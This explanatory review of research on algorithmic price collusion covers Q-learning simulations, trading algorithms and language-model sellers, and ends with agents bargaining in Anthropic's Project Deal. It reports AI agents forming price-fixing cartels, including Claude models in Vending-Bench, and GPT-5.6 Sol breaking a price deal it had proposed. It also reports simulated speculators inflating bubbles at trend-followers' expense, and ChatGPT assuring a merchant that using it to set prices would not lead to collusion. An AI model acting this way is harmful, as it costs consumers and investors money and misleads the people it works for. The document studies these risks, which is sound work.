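Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They ended a session once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range learning and exploration settings, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average.

The sellers reached a collusion index between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. In the main experiment, the index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

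Two control experiments tested whether the high prices depended on conditions that collusion requires in theory. When the sellers gave little weight to future profits (a δ of 0.35), the index fell to 0.16. Sellers that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a rival, also priced close to the competitive level. Rounding could explain part of the remaining gap, since the nearest available price above the competitive one gives an index of about 0.12.

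### What a forced price cut reveals

A seller may keep its price high because its rival would respond to a cut and make it unprofitable. Economists call this genuine collusion. They call it spurious if the seller has failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. Prices can look identical in both cases, but a researcher running a simulation can intervene to tell them apart.

Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period to whatever level would earn it the most in that period. Both sellers then returned to their learned strategies. If the high price came from failed learning alone, the rival should have had no learned punishment to apply, and the cut should have been profitable. If the rival was enforcing the high price, it should have responded by cutting its own price enough to wipe out the gain.

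In sessions where both sellers had settled on 1.78 (between a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92), the rival responded to the forced cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the seller that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit. After small cuts, both sellers went even lower before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level, they would not fall further first.

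### Slow learning and sensitive results

Learning takes a very long time. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods would last eight years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies too slowly to matter for a firm's goals.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their algorithms in a simulator before using them. They tested advance training by pairing trained sellers with new partners. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance would therefore save time, but a firm would still have to repeat some of the learning with real customers, and even 30,000 periods of five minutes each last more than three months.

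Whether sellers collude also depends on how the simulation is designed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning sellers that keep exploring enough do not collude, and finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), sellers took turns setting prices. They learned to collude when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly fell into price cycles, though still above the competitive level.

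The number of available prices matters in the original market too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) kept the training time at two million periods and increased the number of prices from 15 to 100. The average price fell from 64% to 24% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Calvano and colleagues had found a collusion index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the index measures profits and Calvano and colleagues let training continue until behaviour stabilised.

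Den Boer and colleagues also object that the sellers all use the same algorithm, with the same settings, and start at the same moment. The first alternative pricing rule they tried earned more than Q-learning, so a firm would have good reason to switch. In their view, this much synchronisation would itself suggest a cartel agreement. The objection is strong when firms develop their own software independently, but weaker when competitors all buy from one vendor, since they could end up with matching algorithms without agreeing on anything.

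### The dispute over punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also challenge the forced-cut test. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced the original pattern, with the forced cut losing money in 92% of pairs. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, much as it had after an undercut, and prices then returned to their previous levels.

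Their explanation is mechanical. In 89% of pairs, all 225 possible combinations of last period's prices eventually led back to the same long-run prices, so any disturbance would end with a recovery, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 92% of their sessions, but took it as evidence that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation after a price war.

A price war after a price rise does not rule out punishment, because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a rule that enforces a particular price may react to any departure from it. An enforced cartel is harder to reconcile with their finding that a seller could gain by deviating. They froze one seller's strategy and calculated the most profitable long-term response to it, including plans that kept deviating for many periods. That response raised profit by 17.5% on average, and by 10.4% in five pairs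 trained until their behaviour stabilised, as in the original experiment.

The learned responses therefore deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. Planning such a series requires complete knowledge of the rival's strategy, which a real competitor would rarely have, so the high price might still last a long time.

Q-learning sellers, like the no-regret sellers described earlier, can also keep prices high without threats of punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers lock in a high price once they stop experimenting, for any number of firms, and gives a minimum probability that this will happen. The right remedy depends on why the price is high. More experimentation could correct a learning failure, but might not break up a cartel held together by punishment.

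### Trading algorithms that learn restraint

In financial markets, traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $110. Both want to buy, but their purchases push the price up and reduce the profit on every unit. If they don't collude, each ignores how its purchases reduce the other's profit, so together they buy more than a cartel would.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates this problem with Q-learning speculators. The market also contained a market maker, who set the price after seeing the total of incoming orders; "noise traders", who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value; and investors who ignored information about that value. The speculators learned to hold back their trading and earned more than they would have under competition, in two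 different ways.

The first route requires little noise and many inattentive investors. Prices then show fairly well whether a speculator has traded too aggressively. If the price moves much further than restrained trading would explain, both speculators trade aggressively for a while, which lowers profits for both. Dou and colleagues call this a price-trigger strategy. It breaks down when noise is high because the speculators, like a seller who sees only its own sales, struggle to tell cheating from bad luck.

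The second route is a shared learning error. Suppose an aggressive order earns $60 or loses $40 with equal probability, depending on what the noise traders do, while a cautious order always earns $8. The aggressive order is better because it earns $10 on average. But after an unlucky run, its entry in the table falls below $8. The algorithm then stops placing aggressive orders, so the entry stays too low. After a lucky run the entry is too high, but the algorithm keeps placing aggressive orders and soon corrects it. Over time this asymmetry eliminates aggressive trading, even though no speculator is threatening another.

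More experience does not necessarily solve the problem. In the main simulations, the algorithms tried each order size more than a million times on average through random exploration alone. But each new result had a weight of 1%, so after 300 more trials of an order size, all earlier results for it together counted for only about 5%. A few hundred recent trials with bad luck could therefore outweigh many earlier good results.

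As noise increased, profits fell at first because punishment became harder, then rose as the learning error grew. More patient speculators colluded more under the price-trigger strategy, but patience made little difference to the learning error. Both the strategy and the error made prices less informative about the asset's value and the market less liquid, meaning that orders moved prices more.

The speculators needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. At a thousand periods a second, that would take from six hours to 19 months. Learning time is therefore less of an obstacle than in retail, although real markets may change before the speculators finish learning.

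Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say is absent. The objection is reasonable for the learning error, which involves no response to a rival, but the price-trigger strategy is closer to what economists mean by tacit collusion.

### Planning algorithms and price bubbles

More capable algorithms may be able to manipulate other investors as well as hold back. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), published in October, describes follow-up work by the same researchers in which informed speculators manipulate investors who follow price trends. The speculators are still reinforcement-learning algorithms, but with an added planning component that predicts how today's trades will affect later opportunities.

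*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how the speculators respond to good news about an asset by buying together and pushing its price above its true value. Trend-followers buy because the price is rising. The speculators then sell, and the price falls back towards the true value. If the asset was worth $110 and the price reached $120, trend-followers who bought near the top would lose up to $10 a unit.

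Keeping such a scheme together is harder than keeping a price high. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles: each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan once a large bubble exists, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing whoever spoiled the plan. The simulated speculators overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using a more complex form of the price-trigger strategy. They converged on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong. It is unclear how often real markets meet that condition.

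### Training language models to compete

Language models can also learn from profits. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small open models to set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. They ran sessions in groups of eight that shared the same random events, and raised the probability of actions that earned more than the group's average.

Tran and Yu then used a stricter version of the forced-cut test. They copied a running market, made one agent in the copy cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared its rival's next price in the two versions. A seller maximising only its current profit would also lower its price by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of the cut, so a response alone does not show punishment. They counted a cartel as enforced only if the rival lowered its price by more than this and the cut lost money for the agent that made it.

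What an agent learned depended on the opponent it trained against. The table shows how agents based on Qwen3-0.6B, the study's main model, behaved when each later faced a copy of itself.

| Opponent during training | Price between two copies | Response to a 10% cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A seller that matched its last price | Above the monopoly price | None | Yes, in all three training runs |
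| A seller that often undercut it | Well above competitive in seven of nine runs | Full match in the main run | No in four of nine runs; yes in most others |

The agents trained against a price-matching seller had learned that undercutting would bring retaliation, but not how to retaliate themselves. Agents trained against the undercutting seller had learned to match its cuts, so two copies of such an agent could punish each other's price cuts. In the main runs, both kinds of pair charged twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so an investigator could not have distinguished them by prices and profits alone.

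Where enforcement existed, it was weak. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. In two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

No language model learned on its own to start a deliberate price war, although doing so would have stopped the undercutting seller and earned more than matching its price. In each run, the models tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu inserted a price war into one response in ten and trained on the results, the model learned it in all four runs. But in three of those runs, it used the strategy mostly in situations like those where they had inserted it.

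Trading agents earned high profits with even less strategy. In one market, two copies of an agent earned as much as a cartel by placing an order equal to the asset's value every time. Neither copy reacted when the other deviated from this pattern, and the agent traded the same way when it was alone.

For comparison, Tran and Yu applied their test to Q-learning algorithms. In the pricing market, the rival responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found. In the trading market with moderate noise, the rival did not respond and deviating was profitable, which is consistent with the learning error that Dou and colleagues describe.

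These experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, and trained them for at most a few hundred rounds. Larger models might try a wider range of strategies, and even untrained language-model sellers can behave quite differently from these agents. Enforced cartels formed in four of nine runs, but that rate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 14% to 79%).

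### From simulated to real markets

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms avoid a weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory. A Q-learning algorithm has no information about whether its market is real, but a simulated market can still differ from a real one. When Calvano and colleagues let an extra seller enter and leave at random, the collusion index fell below 0.60 and forced price cuts often became profitable. Real sellers also face changing costs and competitors with unfamiliar software.

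Simulations also differ from real markets in the cost of learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes exploration in these simulations as a "costless pre-game". A shop that charged random prices for months would lose money, and its managers would probably intervene before the algorithm had learned anything.

Researchers can use simulations to isolate the causes of collusion by removing a seller's memory, adding noise or changing its training partner. Because firms seldom disclose which algorithms they use or how they configure them, researchers cannot estimate from simulations how common collusion is in real markets.

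The forced-cut test is also difficult to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can copy a live market and rerun it. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a replica of its market, or forcing price changes in some real markets and comparing them with similar markets. The replica would need realistic rivals, because an agent that colludes with one partner may compete with another. Forcing price changes in real markets would give less precise results.

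## Pricing experiments with language-model sellers

A Q-learning seller needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to keep prices high. A language model is already trained, so a firm can give it a goal in plain English and have it set prices the same day. Researchers have been testing such sellers in artificial markets since 2023, mostly the one that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning.

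### Two sellers with an ordinary instruction

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 periods. Each unit costs $1 to supply, and the competitive and monopoly prices are again about $1.47 and $1.92. (The researchers multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10 in some runs, in case the model treated larger amounts differently.)

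In each period the two agents set prices at the same time and could not communicate. Each received the cost of the product, advice not to exceed a certain price, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent wrote down its plans and insights and received them back in the following period. Nobody told the agents how demand depended on price, or that their rival was software.

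Fish and colleagues instructed every agent to make long-run profit its top priority, then varied the next few lines of the prompt. The "profit prompt" repeated this instruction and prohibited actions that would undermine profitability. The "volume prompt" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

The experiment covered 21 markets with each prompt and compared the last 50 periods. Neither prompt told the agents to collude, but prices were above the competitive level with both. Prices were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' total profit came close to the monopoly maximum. The volume prompt's extra information, that undercutting usually sells more, does not explain the difference, because agents with the profit prompt gave the same answer when asked.

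Fish and colleagues updated their paper in August 2026 and report that their findings with GPT-4 extend to GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. The findings also hold when demand fluctuates at random, when one product is more attractive than the other, and when agents are instructed to give less weight to future profit.

### Testing for fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans to find out whether the prospect of retaliation kept the agents from undercutting. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of them.

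An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues also ran an experiment they call implantation. They reset a finished run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and recorded the price it then chose. Across 3,024 replays, the price was about 4 cents higher than in the original run. The increase was 6 cents for agents with the volume prompt and 2 cents for those with the profit prompt, which suggests that the second group was already inclined to avoid price wars.

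Erasing the insights could have affected prices by itself. But when the researchers erased the insights in the same way and implanted sentences about undercutting, prices fell by about 4 cents, so the content of the sentences must matter. The effect is modest, at less than a tenth of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Evidence that the agents actually punish each other is weaker. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent price cut by one seller led the other to cut its price by about 1 cent in the next period, and by about 2 cents in total, counting later periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme. However, the market's demand formula implies that a seller maximising only its current profit would respond with a cut of about 4 cents. The GPT-4 sellers may have set prices to avoid retaliation while doing little to retaliate themselves.

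### Sellers that can talk to each other

Communication lets agents collude explicitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight Claude sellers paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. In the first round, one seller wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate.

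Anthropic then removed the channel. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and matched them to the penny. Matching alone doesn't establish collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices under competition. The more important evidence is how far the prices were above cost.

Anthropic attributes such results partly to copies of one model behaving alike, which can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do best by cooperating, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time.

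Cartels also appear in a longer and less controlled test. In Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models did.

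The improvement did not carry over to the next model. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

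Communication can help agents agree on a price without stopping them from breaking the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that all three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. If most customers choose the cheapest machine, undercutting by one cent reduces the seller's margin from 65 to 64 cents a bottle but wins it most sales.

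### Does collusion survive differences between sellers?

Collusion is easier when the sellers are two copies of one model with the same instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues, whose theory of patience and monitoring appeared earlier, tested what happens when sellers differ. They used the same market and a similar prompt, but based their agents on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to care only about current profit. They ran each setting ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, ending a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

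The collusion index in the table is an estimate based on the average price, the market's demand formula, and the competitive and monopoly prices for the relevant number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Approximate collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
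| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 0.57 |
| Five patient | $1.51 (cheapest seller) | 3% | No stable price |

Unequal patience roughly halved the extra profit, consistent with the patience condition, but prices stayed above the competitive level. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one stayed at $1.60.

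Unequal data had a larger effect. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller that could not see its rival's prices chose $1.60 and stayed there. The other seller tried $1.65, but the first could not see the increase and so did not follow it. The other seller eventually settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

The percentages for three or more sellers need adjusting because Keppo and colleagues compare them with the competitive price for two. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the increases were 46%, 23% and 15%. The 15% is based on the lowest price in the final round, so the other sellers charged at least as much. The five sellers therefore did not compete fully, even though they failed to agree on a price. The three sellers charged $2.00, exactly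 the monopoly price for a market of three, but they might have converged on it only because it is a round number.

Keppo and colleagues also paired the language model with a trained Q-learning seller. The language model tried to hold a steady price while the Q-learning seller kept jumping between prices, and no pair's prices settled within 1,000 rounds. The lowest final price was 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning.

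Other software does not always disrupt collusion, though. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after failing to. From the third round on, the language model matched the program's price, so the two split the customers. The program counted its share as a sale and raised its price again. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but the mechanism is clear, and a firm using such a program would not know that it was taking part in collusion.

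A repeat of the DeepSeek experiments with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, complicates the finding that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price. The price fell to $2.00 when the sellers had unequal patience and to $2.09 when they had unequal data, which Keppo and colleagues see as the same pattern as before. But $2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that the patient sellers lost many of their customers, and their collusion index was only about 0.14, compared with about 0.96 for unequal patience and 0.83 for unequal data. The differences helped shoppers a little but brought the sellers closer to the profit of a perfect cartel.

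### Who leads prices and who collects the profit

Competing firms may also buy their agents from different developers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the market and ran them on the cheapest available models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations.

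| Four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| All Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

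The index for GPT was negative because its sellers' prices drifted upwards until customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. This hurt both sellers and shoppers. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep most markets from settling.

The opening price had a lasting influence. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. Gemini's prices were the highest both at the start and after they settled, so its presence tended to raise prices across the market. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices never fell from $3.00. Each seller in those runs earned less than half of the competitive profit, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

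But most of the profit that Gemini made possible went to its rivals. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. DeepSeek's lower price drew enough customers to give its sellers an index of 0.87, against 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. The gap persisted because, after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22% of the time when a rival had just undercut them.

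Lee compares this to price leadership, a long-standing idea in economics in which the firm that sets a high price bears the cost of holding it while followers price just below. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The order was not fixed, since Claude came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek when there was one seller of each kind. Lee argues that an authority trying to assign blame would find that the firm that led prices up gained relatively little, and might find that the firm that gained most never raised its price.

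A seller that leads on price does not always lose profit by doing so. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues with models of different sizes, the larger model held a steady price early on and the smaller one learned to follow. The larger model then moved to $1.75, just below its follower's $1.80. Bichler and colleagues saw leaders earn both less and more than their rivals in single runs of a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one run, the leader kept its price at the maximum, and its rival took 66% of the profit by going one step lower in a third of the periods. In a run with another model, the agent in the leader's role took 96%.

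Lee's results offer little support for the idea that a mix of developers protects shoppers. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that is not statistically significant. Only the market with one seller of each kind was reliably less collusive than the single-model average. Particular pairings may also have effects, such as Gemini's upward pull on DeepSeek, but confirming them would take more runs. Lee also cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

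### Collusion or miscalculation?

High prices could also come from models that are bad at pricing. This is the best explanation for the drifting GPT sellers and the Gemini sellers stuck at $3.00, but it fits the stronger results less well. When Keppo and colleagues tested their model as a lone seller, it came within 1% of the best price without knowing the demand formula. Two short-sighted copies of the model also found the competitive price.

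Quantity competition, in which firms choose their output rather than their price, provides another check. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models choose both their output and how much to invest in lowering their own costs. Against opponents that followed a fixed or simple competitive rule, the models chose well. Against each other they produced less than competing firms would, and the price rose to as much as twice the competitive level. (That is the figure in the introduction. The abstract's "200% above" would mean three times.)

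The models' investment choices, which affect only a firm's own costs, were close to the best available. But the models restricted output, which affects the price every firm receives. Mere confusion would probably have caused errors in both decisions. In markets with firms of different sizes, the large and medium firms restricted output, while some small ones produced more than the competitive amount.

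Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. Lee summarises a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which GPT-based agents acted for two firms that could each produce two goods. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the good that the other firm could make more cheaply. This was partly ordinary specialisation, which lowers costs, but it also left each good with little or no competition.

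These results do not prove that the models keep prices high by punishing sellers that undercut. Lee calculates that a seller would raise its profit by about 70% if it cut its price to $1.50 while three rivals stayed at the monopoly price. Claude and Gemini rarely responded to undercutting late in a run, so such a cut might well have been profitable then. High prices in those markets may have lasted mainly because no seller tried such a cut.

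### Why the results differ

The information an agent receives matters at least as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues began with agents similar to those of Fish and colleagues, which set a price every period after reading the full record of both sellers' prices. They then changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times. Restricting the agent to 21 possible prices left prices around the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, removed about half of the price increase. When they combined these two changes and also had the agent assign a probability to each price, revising the probabilities only every 50 periods, 13% of the increase remained.

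In the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, consumers kept 15% of the gains from trade when two agents of the first kind competed, but 95% when both agents worked from summaries of their own results and revised their prices at intervals. Hiding a rival's price from an agent does not reliably keep prices low, however. In one mixed market, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that customers would still buy at high prices, and it earned 71% of the profit by pricing just below the rival most of the time.

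Instructions can also evolve without a person writing them. Tian (2026), *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two GPT-5.2 sellers a shared set of extra instructions that started blank. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read the sellers' records and rewrote the instructions to increase the sellers' profit. By the third round, the instructions told sellers to think about their price relative to the competitor's, keep a steady discount and avoid ties. An earlier draft had told them to "ratchet" their prices upward when competitors' prices rose.

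The paper's title overstates the result, because total profit did not change significantly over the three rounds. The sellers had already been charging supracompetitive prices without the extra instructions. Coordination did improve, with steadier prices and each seller's profit moving closer to its monopoly share. The same instructions also worked in four markets that were not used to optimise them. Since both sellers used the same instructions, written to raise their combined profit, the experiment is more like a software vendor tuning a product for competing clients than two firms each improving their own agent.

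The time horizon of an agent's goal can raise or lower its prices. DeepSeek agents with a short-term goal priced competitively, but GPT-5-mini agents with a short-term goal cut prices to about $1.05, barely above cost and well below the competitive price. A firm that deployed such an agent would give up profit, so its managers would have a strong reason to ask for long-run profit instead.

Results can also differ for what seems to be the same kind of model. Four DeepSeek sellers had an index of about 0.57 in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and 0.24 in Lee's. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model that was shown 100 past rounds, while Lee used a cheap model with reasoning off that was shown 20. Keppo and colleagues also allowed up to 1,000 rounds, and their runs took 542 on average to settle. Lee's runs stopped at 200, but a pilot with 300 gave almost the same results, so the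 model and its memory are likelier explanations than run length.

Communication mainly affects how fast sellers reach a high price. The Claude sellers with a private channel had a price floor by round 3, whereas two DeepSeek agents without a channel took nearly 100 rounds for their prices to converge. Even the DeepSeek agents were thousands of times faster than Q-learning. Sellers that changed prices daily would converge in about three months at that rate.

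### Simple markets and real ones

These markets leave out most of what makes pricing difficult. A formula determines what customers buy, costs never change, each seller has one product, and no new competitor can enter. Most of the experiments also use the same demand formula with the same numbers, so similar results across studies may reflect the peculiarities of one market. The set-up appears in well-known papers, so the models might also recognise it. Fish and colleagues raise the related possibility that models learn collusive pricing from published research and court documents about collusion.

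Fish and colleagues accept that their market is simple and that they studied only one time horizon, but point to their tests with random demand and unequal products. They add that they deliberately closed off every channel between the agents except prices. Real sellers' agents may have other channels, as in Vending-Bench, so collusion could be more severe outside the laboratory. Bichler and colleagues chose a market with identical products because high prices are hard to sustain there. Most standard learning algorithms end up pricing close to cost in such a market, but some language-model agents did not.

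Keppo and colleagues argue that there is not yet enough public data to study language-model pricing in the field, and that an experiment can vary one difference between sellers at a time, which is rarely possible in real markets. They withheld the demand formula from their agents because real firms don't know theirs. They decline to explain how the models arrive at high prices, arguing that shoppers pay the same whatever the reason.

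These answers address the missing market details better than the absence of human managers. A manager would surely step in if sales collapsed at $3.00, so the most extreme results are unlikely in practice. But the same manager would have no reason to look closer at a steady price of $1.80 with healthy profits.

Even a manager who did ask might get false reassurance. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, whether using it to help set prices would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers. It replied that it would not, and that coordinating prices with competitors was illegal in many places. Both sellers in their main experiment also ran on GPT-4.

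## Experiments with buying and bargaining agents

In most of the pricing experiments, a formula determined what customers bought. Researchers have also used language models as buyers to study how a customer's agent can lose money to the agent it deals with. The customer's agent may bargain less well, act on false information, or have a predictable habit that a seller can exploit, such as accepting the first offer.

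### A market for colleagues' belongings

The best evidence on unequal bargaining comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack for a week without consulting anyone.

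Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned about this difference only after answering a survey. Goods changed hands according to the results of just one all-Opus run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

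Every run offered the same goods, so each item's price could be compared across agents. Across 782 deals, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12–13% of the mean price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

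Anthropic also reports that prices averaged $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the same-item estimate for buyers, probably because the two groups traded different goods. Even the same-item estimates may not measure haggling alone, because agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder.

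### Did people notice the worse deals?

In the survey, participants saw the results of all four runs and rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

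These participants had more information than an ordinary shopper, who never sees what another agent would have achieved. But an average near 4 could hide some deals that were unfair to buyers and others that were unfair to sellers, and 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. They were also trading with colleagues at a median price of $12, so they had little reason to scrutinise what they paid, and might have looked more closely at the price of a used car. Still, as in the earlier headphone example, people could detect a 12% disadvantage only by comparing many deals.

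### Instructions, training and private information

In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. A 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform, so the question is open. If the *Project Deal* result holds more widely, better instructions will not make up for a weaker model.

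More reasoning does not always get an agent the best deal. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tests selling agents that must find out which of several buyers will pay the most. In one of its markets, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted 3.8 buyers on average but closed the deal with the best one only 46.5% of the time. An agent trained for such negotiations with reinforcement learning contacted 2.4 buyers and did better, because it delayed agreement until the best buyer had raised its offer. A firm that negotiates every day could afford this kind of training more easily than a household.

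A buyer's agent can also reveal too much in its first message. In the supply-contract negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, opening offers varied with the buyer's private information, so a seller could have inferred some of it. Opening terms also correlated with final terms, more strongly when the buyer went first. The opening offer may have pulled the final terms towards it, or both may have reflected the same private information.

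### Buyers that take the first offer

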